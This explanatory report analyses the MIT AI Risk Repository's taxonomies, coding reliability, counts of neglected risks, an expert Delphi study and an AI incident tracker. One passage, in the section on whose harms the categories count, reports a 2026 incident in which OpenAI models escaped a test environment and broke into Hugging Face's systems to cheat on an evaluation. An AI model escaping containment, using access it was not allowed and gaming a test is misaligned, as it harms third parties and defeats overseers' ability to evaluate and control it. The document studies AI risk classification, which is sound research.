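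To code real entries, the team first split "cause" into two questions, about where the risk came from and about intention. Three authors tried this and found "cause" too broad, since intention and timing are also causes in a sense. They replaced it with "actor", and allowed for actors that were neither human nor AI because one paper mentioned aliens. After a second trial, they cut each question to two main answers and "Other". Four experts and potential users then reviewed the scheme. One objected that a tool can be involved in a harm without being an actor, as a gun is in a shooting, so the team changed "actor" to "entity".

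| Question | Main answers | "Other" |
|---|---|---|
| Entity: whose decision or action causes the risk? | Human; AI | Another cause, or ambiguous |
| Intent: was the outcome expected when pursuing a goal? | Intentional; unintentional | Both, or not clearly stated |
| Timing: when does the risk occur? | Pre-deployment; post-deployment | Both, or not clearly stated |

The simplification makes the database harder to filter by timing. An early draft of the scheme had separate codes for "both" and "unclear", but the final one merges them into "Other". That code covers the energy that generative models consume in training and in later use, as well as phrases like "Resilience against adversarial attacks and distribution shift", which give no timing. Someone who filters for pre-deployment risks will therefore miss every risk that a document explicitly places both before and after deployment. A quarter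 of all entries have "Other" for timing.

In the same round of review, the team received a suggestion to record how severe and how probable each risk is. This would have been useful to policymakers, but the team left it for future work.

#### The Domain Taxonomy

To classify risks by subject, the team chose *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022) by Weidinger and colleagues, which covers only language models. It was one of the most cited and most complete frameworks in the collection. Saeri coded the 777 entries of the first version in three batches, and the categories changed after each batch.

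| Stage | Main changes | Areas | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues (2022) | Starting point | 6 | 20 |
| After 100 entries | New area for technical failures and safety; new subcategories for security attacks, AI races and governance failure | 7 | 24 |
| After 100 more | Labels broadened beyond language models; some subcategories merged | 7 | 22 |
| After the remaining 577 | Misaligned goals separated from dangerous capabilities | 7 | 23 |
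| April 2025 update | Multi-agent risks added | 7 | 24 |

The seven areas, which the team calls domains, are discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harms; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. The first six still closely resemble the six areas that Weidinger and colleagues devised for language models. The seventh began as a place for entries that fit nowhere else and is now the largest. It covers AI systems that pursue their own goals, systems that don't work well, systems that nobody can explain, and the welfare of AI systems. If the team had started from a taxonomy of AGI risks, it would probably have split this material into several domains and merged some of the others.

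Smaller decisions also changed what users can count. Autonomous weapons had their own subcategory after the first batch, but they now fall under a subdomain that also covers cyberattacks. Harm to animals never had its own subcategory, and the repository files Coghlan and Parker's framework, which is entirely about animals, under environmental harm. Hagendorff complained that the ethics literature ignores animals, but users can't check this against the repository's subdomain counts because no subdomain counts harm to animals separately. The last change to the original 23 subdomains, by contrast, split one large category into two medium-sized ones, misaligned goals and dangerous capabilities, without any change in the literature.

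### Coding one risk through both

Slattery and colleagues give the example of a person who uses a language model to generate fake news for political gain. In Yampolskiy's scheme this is pathway B, on purpose after deployment. The Causal Taxonomy classifies it by entity (human), intent (intentional) and timing (post-deployment). The Domain Taxonomy places it under malicious actors and misuse, in the subdomain for disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale.

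The codes depend on how a document words the risk, because coders record the risk as the document presents it. Three invented descriptions of political falsehoods show how much difference this makes. A coder who followed the rules would probably treat them like this:

| Wording in the document | Entity | Intent | Timing | Subdomain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A campaign uses a language model to write false stories about an opponent | Human | Intentional | Post-deployment | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale |
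| A language model makes up a story about a candidate, and voters believe it | AI | Unintentional | Post-deployment | False or misleading information |
| Floods of false AI-written stories leave voters unable to agree on basic facts | Other | Other | Post-deployment | Pollution of the information ecosystem |

Only the second and third are filed under the misinformation domain. The first arguably belongs there too, and Slattery and colleagues say that AI-generated disinformation is relevant to both domains. They accept that domains overlap, but the coder has to choose the single most relevant one for each entry. This rule prevents double counting, but it also keeps most deliberate lying out of the misinformation domain, which partly explains that domain's low count. A user who wants everything on political falsehoods has to look in at least two domains.

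The causal codes have a similar weakness, because they record whom a document's sentence names rather than who is responsible for the risk. "Models leak personal data" gets the code for AI, and "developers train models on personal data without consent" gets the code for humans, although both may describe the same event. The team admits that dividing entities into human and AI simplifies risks that arise when people and systems interact. It says the timing codes also simplify, because developers now deploy, monitor and retrain models in continuous cycles.

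Anyone citing a subdomain by number also needs to know which list the number comes from. In the paper, 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 is fraud and scams. The live web page, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, swaps the two numbers.

### Versions and updates

The MIT AI Risk Initiative, the project to which the repository now belongs, has published four versions.

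| Version | Date | Documents | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2024 | 43 | 777 |
| 2 | December 2024 | 56 | Over 1,000 |
| 3 | April 2025 | 65 | 1,612 |
| 4 | December 2025 | 74 | 1,725 |

The last two updates each added nine documents, but going by the totals, the first added several hundred entries and the second just over a hundred. (MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) gives the second figure as about 200.) The difference comes from how finely each document divides its subject, and perhaps from how much of it the extractor copied. One document in version 2, by Zeng and colleagues (2024), has more than 300 risk categories, about as many as the number of entries that update added from all 13 of its documents, so the extractor almost certainly did not copy them all. The number of entries on a subject is therefore a poor guide to how many people have written about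 it, and the share of documents that mention it is a better one.

Anyone can suggest a document through a form on the website or by email. According to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024), at least one team member checks each suggestion against the inclusion criteria, and a public log lists what the team accepted and rejected. The team accepted 22 of 44 suggestions between May 2024 and March 2025, and 9 of 78 from then until December 2025. The acceptance rate may have fallen because most of the eligible frameworks were already in the database, or because suggestions became less suitable as more people heard about the project.

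Updates have come more slowly than planned. At the end of 2024, the MIT AI Risk Initiative planned to publish one every quarter of 2025, but it published only two that year. Slattery and colleagues now describe a cycle of two reviews a year, yet in August 2026 the newest version on the Initiative's list of resources was still the one from December 2025. They have promised to say on the website if the database becomes a static archive. Until a fifth version appears, the repository will contain little about risks first described in 2026.

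### How far to trust the coding

One person coded each entry and discussed difficult cases with the team. Since version 2, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the person who codes an update has also extracted its risks, so nobody independently repeats either step. A mistake in copying a risk could affect its classification. Slattery and colleagues say that duplicating both steps would reduce the risk of bias and error.

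They also say that they have not tested whether people outside the team would classify risks the same way. The paper's agreement rates, 91% in the practice round and 100% in the full-text check, are for whether a document belongs in the collection. Deciding whether a sentence about fake news belongs under misinformation or misuse is a different and probably harder judgement. It would take little effort to have two outsiders each code the same 200 entries from the published definitions and compare their answers with the team's.

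Until someone does this, readers can be fairly confident in the large differences between subdomains, since it would take many errors to make a crowded subdomain a thin one. The sizes of the small subdomains are less certain, because a coder who reads a few borderline cases differently could double a subdomain that has only a handful of entries. These are also the subdomains people look at to find neglected risks.

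The team coded 1,506 of the 1,725 entries (87%) against the Domain Taxonomy, leaving 219 without a domain. They describe the final taxonomy as able to code all *relevant* risks, so that claim depends partly on what the team counted as relevant. Some of the 219 may be headings too broad to place, and others may be risks for which the taxonomy has no good category. The 219 entries are a good place to start looking for gaps in the taxonomy.

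The restriction to English is harder to correct using the database alone. Chinese institutions are well represented, with frameworks from Tsinghua University, Peking University and a national standards committee, but only through documents available in English. A risk discussed mainly in Chinese, Spanish or Arabic would look neglected in the repository even if people had written a lot about it.

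## What the repository's counts show about neglected risks

Slattery and colleagues report the percentage of documents that mention each subdomain of the MIT repository and the percentage of entries they filed under it. The table gives both percentages for the seven domains, but only the percentage of documents for the 24 subdomains.

| Domain | Documents | Entries | Share of documents for each subdomain |
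|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 70% | 14% | Unfair discrimination 63%; toxic content 33%; unequal performance across groups 16% |
| Privacy and security | 67% | 13% | Loss of privacy 56%; security attacks 34% |
| Misinformation | 47% | 5% | False or misleading information 37%; pollution of the information ecosystem 16% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 73% | 16% | Cyberattacks and weapons 60%; disinformation and surveillance 51%; fraud and scams 37% |
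| Human-computer interaction | 52% | 7% | Loss of human agency 34%; overreliance 33% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 77% | 19% | Inequality and job quality 44%; concentration of power 41%; environmental harm 38%; devaluation of human effort 32%; governance failure 27%; competitive dynamics 21% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 78% | 26% | Lack of capability or robustness 56%; misaligned goals 49%; lack of transparency 30%; dangerous capabilities 26%; multi-agent risks 7%; AI welfare and rights 3% |

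The shares of entries add up to 100%, so they seem to leave out the 219 entries that have no domain.

The median document mentions 8 of the 24 subdomains, with a range of 1 to 20. The broadest, by Gipiškis and colleagues (2024), covers general-purpose AI systems but omits AI welfare, unequal performance across groups, pollution of the information ecosystem and the devaluation of human effort. Low coverage can reflect a narrow scope rather than a flaw. Ji and colleagues' survey, for example, mentions only three subdomains because it focuses on AI alignment. Coverage also depends on how many subdomains there are. When the team added multi-agent risks as the 24th, coverage for a document that mentioned eight fell from 35% to 33%.

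### What the small percentages mean

AI welfare appears in two documents (3%), and multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with each other, appear in five (7%). Unequal performance across groups and pollution of the information ecosystem appear in 12 documents each. The paper gives 21% for competitive dynamics (companies or countries racing to build AI), which implies about 15 documents, but its document-by-document list marks only 14. The percentages should be out of the 72 documents the team could code, but several fit a total of 73 better. The counts for AI welfare and multi-agent risks are the same with either total.

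When so few documents mention a risk, it matters who wrote them. The two that mention AI welfare are a literature review by Meek and colleagues (2016) and a taxonomy of systemic risks by Uuk and colleagues (2025). Slattery and Uuk worked on both that taxonomy and the repository, so only one document from outside the repository team lists AI welfare. The taxonomy is also one of the five documents on multi-agent risks. Stephen Casper, who worked on the repository, co-wrote another of the five (Anwar and colleagues, 2024). These overlaps don't make the documents unsuitable, but they mean that the percentages overstate the already limited evidence of outside interest.

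One document can change these figures a lot. A single new framework with a line about AI welfare would raise the count by half.

### Counting entries gives a different answer

A subdomain's share of entries, like the total, depends partly on how finely each document divides its subject. The subdomain totals in this table are estimates, because the paper doesn't print the number of entries in each subdomain. It does give percentages for each subdomain by entity, intent and timing, and only certain totals could produce those percentages. For AI welfare, every figure is one third or two thirds, which suggests three entries.

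| Subdomain | Documents | Share of entries | Entries (estimated) | Entries per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI welfare and rights | 2 | Under 1% | 3 | 1.5 |
| Multi-agent risks | 5 | 3% | About 50 | About 10 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 12 | 1% | 17 | 1.4 |
| Pollution of the information ecosystem | 12 | 1% | 22 | 1.8 |
| Competitive dynamics | 14 or 15 | 1% | About 20 | 1.4 |
| False or misleading information | 27 | 3% | About 50 | About 2 |

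Multi-agent risks and false information have about the same number of entries, but more than five times as many documents mention false information. Similar entry counts therefore don't mean that people who write about AI risk are equally interested in both.

Much of the difference probably comes from the report by Hammond and colleagues (2025). They describe three ways for groups of AI systems to fail (miscoordination, conflict and collusion) and seven factors that make failure more likely, including network effects and selection pressures. Each factor can supply several entries. For example, PromptRiskDB's *Threat intelligence atlas*, a website that reproduces parts of the database, lists an entry for "emergent capabilities" under "emergent agency", one of the seven factors. The subdomain already had 3% of all entries in April 2025, when only three documents covered multi-agent risks. The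 repository has since added two more, and the share is still 3%.

Competitive dynamics shows the opposite pattern. It appears in 21% of documents but accounts for only 1% of entries, because documents that mention an AI race tend to list it only once.

Entry counts and document counts can also rank common risks differently. Toxic content has more entries than unfair discrimination (8% against 6%), but only about half as many documents mention it. This is probably because toxic content divides easily into hate speech, violence, extremism, pornography and so on, and a document that lists these separately gets an entry for each.

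The share of documents is also flawed, because it gives one line in a long list as much weight as a whole report on the subject and counts related documents separately. Three of the 12 documents on unequal performance across groups are the overlapping papers by Weidinger and colleagues, and counting those as one would reduce the total to 10.

### Risks before and after deployment

The causal codes apply to entries in every domain.

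| Question | Main answers | Other or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI 42%; human 38% | 20% |
| Intent | Intentional 35%; unintentional 35% | 30% |
| Timing | Before deployment 13%; after deployment 62% | 25% |

The most common combination, at 18% of entries, is a person deliberately causing harm with a deployed AI system. A deployed AI system causing harm unintentionally is second, at 14%.

Slattery and colleagues suggest that too much attention to deployed systems could distract people from dangers that arise during development. They define deployment as the point when end users, rather than only developers, are using a product, so an accident with a model that a company uses only in its own laboratories counts as pre-deployment. Such accidents may well deserve more attention, but the 13% is weak evidence that they are neglected.

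Many harms can reach people only after release. A biased hiring tool rejects nobody until an employer uses it, even if the bias came from the training data. The coders recorded when a document presents the risk as occurring, and they placed 61% of entries on unfair discrimination after deployment and only 16% before. A low share before deployment therefore partly reflects when people get hurt, and is weak evidence of whether writers think developers should act earlier.

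The "other" code for timing also contains some entries that concern development, because it includes risks that occur both before and after deployment. The true share of entries that concern development could be anywhere from 13% to 38%. The uncertainty is greatest for some of the risks where development matters most. Nearly half of the entries on AI systems pursuing their own goals are coded "other" for timing, as are 55% of those on competitive dynamics.

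At least one risk from before deployment appears in 59% of documents, so most writers of general frameworks have thought about this period, although they list fewer risks from it than from after deployment. Slattery and colleagues have a stronger case about risks that people cause before deployment, which make up only about 5% to 7% of entries. Even here, they accept that the right balance would depend on how often each kind of harm happens and how serious it is, neither of which the repository records.

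### When a risk is rarely listed

A low count in the repository means that few frameworks list a risk. It doesn't by itself show that few researchers study that risk, because the repository excludes documents that cover only a single category. Researchers could publish 500 papers on AI welfare next year without changing its count of two. The team said at the launch that the database might miss emerging risks and those specific to one field, according to ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*. A low count is better evidence of little research for some subdomains than for others.

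#### Unequal performance across groups

The case that a risk is neglected is probably weakest for this subdomain, which covers systems that work less well for some people than for others, such as a language model that performs poorly in languages with little training data. Fairness in machine learning is its own research field, but the exclusion rule leaves out most of that literature. Slattery and colleagues themselves say that awareness of discrimination has led to new work on fairer systems.

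The neighbouring subdomain, unfair discrimination, appears in 63% of documents. Coders had to choose one subdomain per entry, so a framework that lists "bias" probably counts only towards discrimination, even if its writers also meant unequal accuracy. Merging the two subdomains would remove this gap.

#### Pollution of the information ecosystem and competitive dynamics

Both of these categories are also similar to large ones. A warning that fake videos will make people distrust all news could go under disinformation, and a warning that regulators can't keep up with competing companies could go under governance failure.

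Both risks appear more often in the documents added after the first release. In that release, each appeared in 12% of documents (five of 43), according to MIT CSAIL, the computer science laboratory that announced it. Of the 31 documents added since, seven (23%) mention pollution of the information ecosystem and at least nine (29%) mention competitive dynamics. The later documents cover slightly more subdomains on average, about nine compared with about eight, but this difference is too small to explain why coverage of the two risks roughly doubled.

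Growing interest may explain some of the increase. But several of the later additions that mention these risks date from 2022 and 2023, so they already existed when the team made its first search, and they raised the count because the team found more of the literature. This is a reason to be careful with any low figure in the repository, since the next 30 documents could change it again.

#### Multi-agent risks

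The 7% for multi-agent risks is probably too low even as a measure of how many of the 74 documents discuss them. The team added the category only in the April 2025 update, when the collection already contained 56 documents, and none of those 56 is counted as covering multi-agent risks.

At least one of the earlier documents probably mentioned multi-agent risks. Gabriel and colleagues (2024), for example, devote part of their report on AI assistants to how assistants acting for different people might cooperate. The repository lists that report under 16 subdomains, but multi-agent risks is not one of them. The repository paper's notes on how the categories changed do not mention the new subdomain or any recoding of earlier entries. The coders most likely applied the new subdomain only to documents they added from then on, although the zeros alone don't prove it.

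If so, it is fairer to look only at the 18 documents from the April and December 2025 updates, which could have received the multi-agent code. Five of them (28%) mention multi-agent risks, about the same as the repository-wide figure for governance failure. Excluding the paper by Hammond and colleagues, which is entirely about multi-agent risks, the count is four of 17, or 24%. The sample is small, and its documents are newer than the rest.

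The age of the other documents also matters. By the dates in the paper, 42 of the 74 are from 2023 or earlier and only 11 are from 2025. AI agents were not yet in wide use when most of them appeared. Even in 2025, Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, a summary of Hammond and colleagues' work, said that most of the dynamics it described had not yet emerged. The absence of these dynamics from a 2021 framework is therefore weak evidence about whether people neglect them now.

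Specialist work also exists outside the collection's 74 documents. Gradient Institute's *New Report Analysing Multi-Agent Risks*, for example, introduces guidance for organisations that control all the agents in a system, and warns that a group of individually safe agents may not be safe as a group. The repository is therefore poor evidence that multi-agent risks are under-studied, though they could still be.

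#### AI welfare

These explanations work less well for AI welfare. This subdomain covers the possibility that AI systems become able to feel pleasure or pain and that people then mistreat them. The team created the category while coding the first version, so they could have applied it to any document added later. No other subdomain would obviously absorb its entries. The topic's age doesn't explain much either. Slattery and colleagues call AI welfare an emerging area, but one of the two documents that mention it is from 2016 and is among the two oldest in the collection. The other appeared nine years later.

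General frameworks leave out AI welfare. Their writers may think harm to AI systems is unlikely, or they may take "AI risk" to mean harm to people and treat AI welfare as a separate subject. The omission doesn't show that nobody studies it, because philosophers and scientists of consciousness write about whether an AI system could be sentient, and the exclusion rule would remove a paper devoted to that question.

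A risk's absence from general frameworks still matters, because many people will consult only one framework and never learn about the risks it leaves out. Slattery told MIT CSAIL that decision-makers who rely on incomplete overviews could develop shared blind spots. The counts support this worry well, since they describe the kind of document such people would read. Finding out whether researchers have also neglected a risk would require a search of the specialist literature.

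### Whose harms the categories count

Another objection is that the categories themselves give more weight to some people's harms than to others'. Domino and Weedon (2026), in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, argue from a human rights perspective that people choose which risks to name and measure, so risk is not simply a property of AI models. Those choices influence which harms get attention and who has to deal with them. If a taxonomy describes a danger as a fault in the model, readers will look for a technical fix and may not ask who should compensate the people it hurt. Domino and Weedon direct much of their criticism at AI companies, whose taxonomies also serve the companies' own needs, but they include the MIT repository among their academic examples and say that no taxonomy is neutral.

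One of their examples is an incident from 2026 in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get material for cheating on an evaluation. News reports described a "rogue" agent and out-of-control AI. An independent investigation also listed several human decisions about the design and configuration of the test. The repository's entity code would depend on which account a framework gave, and Domino and Weedon would say the choice of account is part of the problem.

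Slattery and colleagues partly address doubts about their coding by copying risks in the sources' own terms. The MIT AI Risk Initiative links every entry to its source, so a reader who disagrees with a code can check the original wording. This guards against the team changing what other people said. It also shows where entries on the same subject give different causes. For privacy, 60% of entries give AI as the cause, 26% give humans, and the rest are unclear or give something else.

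But copying the sources faithfully also reproduces their omissions. Of the 74 documents, 55 have a corresponding author in the United States, the United Kingdom, China or Germany. Slattery and colleagues also name India, Brazil, Iran and Türkiye, among others, but no African country. Google DeepMind is the most common affiliation, with six documents. A risk that worries people in poorer countries may be missing from the database if these writers rarely consider it.

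Using the sources' own terms keeps the entries faithful to the sources, but it does much less for the counts, because risks are counted by subdomain and the team decided where each subdomain begins and ends. For instance, the team put AI welfare under AI system safety because "safety" could mean protecting AI systems from people as well as people from AI systems. AI welfare has its own subdomain, so it has a published figure that people can cite as evidence of neglect, while harm to animals has none. The sources' exact wording helps coders choose among the available categories, but they can't choose a category that the team didn't create.

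From a human rights point of view, the most important omission is that neither taxonomy classifies risks by who is harmed. The subdomain for inequality and job quality appears in 44% of documents and covers both office workers who could lose their jobs to AI and the poorly paid people, some of them refugees or prisoners, who prepare data for AI companies. The published figures don't show how many of those documents mention these data workers. The licence allows anyone to copy and re-sort the database, so another team could code the same quotations by who suffers the harm, and would probably get a different list of neglected risks.

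## Comparing the map with expert rankings and recorded incidents

The MIT repository does not record how likely or how serious each risk is. Two related projects add this kind of information, using the same 24 subdomains. In one, experts estimated how much harm each risk would cause over five years. In the other, a language model sorts reports of harm to which AI has contributed.

### How the expert study worked

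In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions separately and anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds, they see how the others answered and why, and can then change their own answers.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. The team emailed people on its own list, asked them to suggest colleagues, contacted professional networks and let anyone volunteer through a public form. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. Of the 826 people the team invited from its list or on a colleague's suggestion, 163 (20%) completed the survey. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people finished all of them.

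Each expert estimated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely each level was by 2030. The scale covers ten types of harm, including these three:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
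|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

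If a risk could cause several types of harm, experts had to use the highest level that applied, according to MIT FutureTech. A "catastrophe" in this study can therefore mean a million deaths or $100 billion lost to scams. One panellist pointed out that a year's lost work for a million software engineers on $100,000 salaries would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole was flourishing. They also asked where to put a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion, which fits no level. The gap appeared when the team raised the threshold for catastrophe after a pilot test, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year.

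The experts made each estimate under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the second description short, and they accept that the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

### What the panel estimated

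The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. The table shows the five with the highest mean severity and the share of repository documents that mention each.

| Risk | Repository documents | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 26% | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
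| Competitive dynamics | 21% | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 60% | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 41% | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

The order of these five means very little, since only 0.05 points separate the first from the last. The estimates are also uncertain. For weapons and cyberattacks, the 95% confidence interval for the chance of catastrophe runs from 15% to 28%.

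Mean severity also treats every step on the scale as equal, although each level of financial loss is roughly 100 times the one below. False information can therefore score almost as high as dangerous capabilities despite its much lower chance of catastrophe. If risks were ranked by their chance of catastrophe under pragmatic mitigations, environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) would replace competitive dynamics and false information in the top five.

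Typical severity scores clustered around "substantial", but the experts differed sharply on how likely a catastrophe was. They disagreed more about misaligned AI, dangerous capabilities, power centralization and AI welfare, which have no past record to base an estimate on. On misaligned AI, for example, one panellist doubted that AI tools were advanced enough to form their own goals, while another thought the risk of catastrophe was significant for systems with hidden autonomy. The panel agreed more about who is exposed and who should act. It rated AI users and the public as most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI.

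Saeri and colleagues warn that their panellists are specialists in AI risk with no track record as forecasters. Specialists often give extreme outcomes a higher probability than skilled generalist forecasters. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, but one defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

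All the experts also picked up to three of the 24 risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 27% of experts, followed by power centralization (24%) and disinformation, pollution of the information ecosystem and dangerous capabilities (22% each). If the choices had been spread evenly, at most 12.5% of experts would have chosen each risk, so the most popular choice got only about twice an even share.

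### Which risks look neglected

The median subdomain appears in 34% of the repository's documents. Weapons and cyberattacks appear in 60%, more than any other subdomain except unfair discrimination, so they are not neglected in general frameworks. Power centralization and false information are also above the median. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics are below it, and they look neglected relative to how much they concern the panel.

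Much of the mismatch for dangerous capabilities may come from how the two projects count. As Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon fits both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Panellists could have the same disaster in mind when they rated both risks, but the repository's coders had to file each entry under one of them. If the two subdomains were merged, their coverage would be at least 60% and they would no longer appear neglected.

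The case for competitive dynamics is stronger. An AI race does harm mainly by making accidents and misuse more likely, so a framework that lists harms can easily leave it out, whereas an expert asked about its severity will consider the harms it could lead to. However, the repository's later additions mention it more often.

Pollution of the information ecosystem may be more neglected than any of the panel's five most severe risks. As many experts chose it among their top concerns as chose dangerous capabilities, but only 16% of documents mention it.

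The panel's answers are little help with AI welfare, the subdomain whose low count in the repository was hardest to explain away. None of the ten types of harm on the severity scale covered harm to AI systems. The team told panellists to adapt the human rights column, and several said their ratings reflected confusion about the question. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main charts and say its low ratings do not show that experts think it unimportant.

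The panel's self-declared expertise is more informative here. Forty-eight experts (18%) claimed knowledge of AI welfare, which appears in 3% of documents, and 109 (40%) claimed knowledge of multi-agent risks, which appear in 7%. People may overstate what they know, but these figures support the suspicion that more specialists work on each subject than a count of general frameworks would suggest.

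### Who the experts were

Of the panellists whose region is known, 79% were from North America or Europe, two were from Africa and three were from Latin America and the Caribbean. About 68% were men. Universities employed 45% of those who named a type of organisation, and leading AI companies employed 4%. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried about it than other AI experts. The survey's design may have added to this effect, because people rated the severity of risks in their own field. The 68 people who rated competitive dynamics were not the same group as the 34 who rated environmental harm, so part of the difference between two risks' ratings may come from who rated them.

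Many panellists probably knew the repository. Saeri, Slattery and Stephen Casper worked on both projects. The Delphi paper's author list includes many of the panellists. It also includes Rokas Gipiškis, who led the broadest framework in the repository, and Scott McLean, who led the review of AGI risks.

Familiarity may matter less than the survey itself, since every panellist read the repository's definitions before rating anything, and those definitions probably influenced the answers. "Mass harm" is part of the full name of the weapons subdomain and appears twice in the definition of dangerous capabilities, which encourages high ratings for both. Panellists also could not rate a risk that was missing from the list, such as harm to animals. Saeri and colleagues say they chose the taxonomy partly because its categories were designed not to overlap and to cover every risk, but they also accept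 that some do overlap. The study therefore can't show whether the repository's categories are good.

However, unfair discrimination, the subdomain with the highest coverage in the repository, is missing from the panel's top five on both severity and concern.

### Sorting reports of harm

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harms and near misses involving AI, many of them news stories. Anyone can submit a report, and editors from the Responsible AI Collaborative, which maintains the database, review it. The database's page *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* lists additions from September 2026, including one about an AI note-taking tool that wrongly recorded an Australian patient as using psychedelic mushrooms. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports a count of more than 750 incidents.

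Simon Mylius built a tool that uses a language model to classify these incidents, presented as a proof of concept in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025). It became the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which covers 1,600 incidents according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. The model assigns each incident a cause, domain and subdomain from the repository's taxonomies. It also rates the severity of 13 types of harm listed in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*. Ten are the same as in the Delphi study, and the other three are psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's knowledge and beliefs) and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

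The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* shows its current counts by domain in interactive charts. Its written summary puts malicious actors first and AI system safety second. In an earlier version, based on about 1,200 incidents, these two domains accounted for 35% and 22% of incidents. Malicious actors accounted for 57% of the incidents from 2025.

The AI Incident Database gives more detailed numbers for an even earlier set of 988 incidents. The table compares these incidents with the repository's entries, because each incident and each entry has only one domain.

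| Domain | Share of repository entries | Incidents | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 16% | 283 | 29% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 26% | 261 | 26% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 14% | 219 | 22% |
| Misinformation | 5% | 109 | 11% |
| Privacy and security | 13% | 76 | 8% |
| Human-computer interaction and socioeconomic harms, combined | 26% | 40 at most | 4% |

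The matching 26% for AI system safety is misleading. Of the 261 incidents in this domain, 253 involved systems that did not work well enough, which leaves at most eight for misaligned goals, dangerous capabilities and everything else. The repository's entries are spread much more evenly.

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share involving unreliable systems fell. TIME reported that incidents involving human-computer interaction, such as psychosis linked to ChatGPT, rose in 2025.

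### How well the model agrees with people

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test of the classifications. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents, then discussed their differences and agreed on final ratings. The team compared the ratings from eight language models with these final ratings.

The two reviewers did not agree closely with each other. Their agreement on severity of harm was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. For domains and causes, several models matched the final answers at least as often as the reviewers had matched each other. For subdomains, some models fell short of the reviewers by about one incident in ten. Four of the eight models did worse than chance at sorting incidents by risk level under the European Union's AI Act. After the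 team rewrote the instructions for that task, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, equalled or beat the reviewers' agreement on every taxonomy.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. The team developed the new instructions on the same ten incidents it used to test them, so the result may not hold for others. The comparison also favours the models, because they were scored against final answers that discussion had probably cleared of some mistakes, while the reviewers' own score compares their first attempts. Human agreement on severity is also a low standard to match. The test covered ten types of harm but not the three newer ones. The MIT AI Risk Initiative plans to run a larger study and set aside some incidents for checking.

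### What the tracker can't see

In *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, a talk at the US standards agency NIST, Thompson said that reporting is voluntary and most harm from AI never reaches the database. An incident is more likely to be recorded if it has an identifiable victim and makes a good news story, as a fake video of a celebrity does. A company may keep quiet about an AI-assisted break-in, and someone denied a loan by a biased system may never find out why. A rise in reported fraud could therefore mean more fraud, more interest from journalists or both.

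The tracker also rates one incident at a time, so it misses harms that build up over many events. The MIT AI Risk Initiative gives the example of workers losing jobs to AI. If 10,000 firms each hire one fewer translator, the total harm may be large, but there is no single event to report. An older page of the *AI Incident Tracker* counts no more than three socioeconomic or environmental incidents in any year, but we can infer almost nothing from that about how much harm of this kind AI has caused.

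The AI Risk Navigator website shows the repository and the incidents side by side. Each incident gets only one domain, even if it involves several, and *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) gives this as a reason for caution in comparing the incidents with the repository.

### Reading the three counts together

The repository covers the risks that framework writers mention, the Delphi study what a panel expected in late 2025, and the tracker what people have reported. The table compares them for eight subdomains. The incident numbers come from the set of 988, and the two small ones are estimates, calculated by subtracting the published subdomain numbers from their domain's total.

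| Subdomain | Repository documents | In the panel's five most severe | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of capability or robustness | 56% | No | 253 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 37% | No | 193 |
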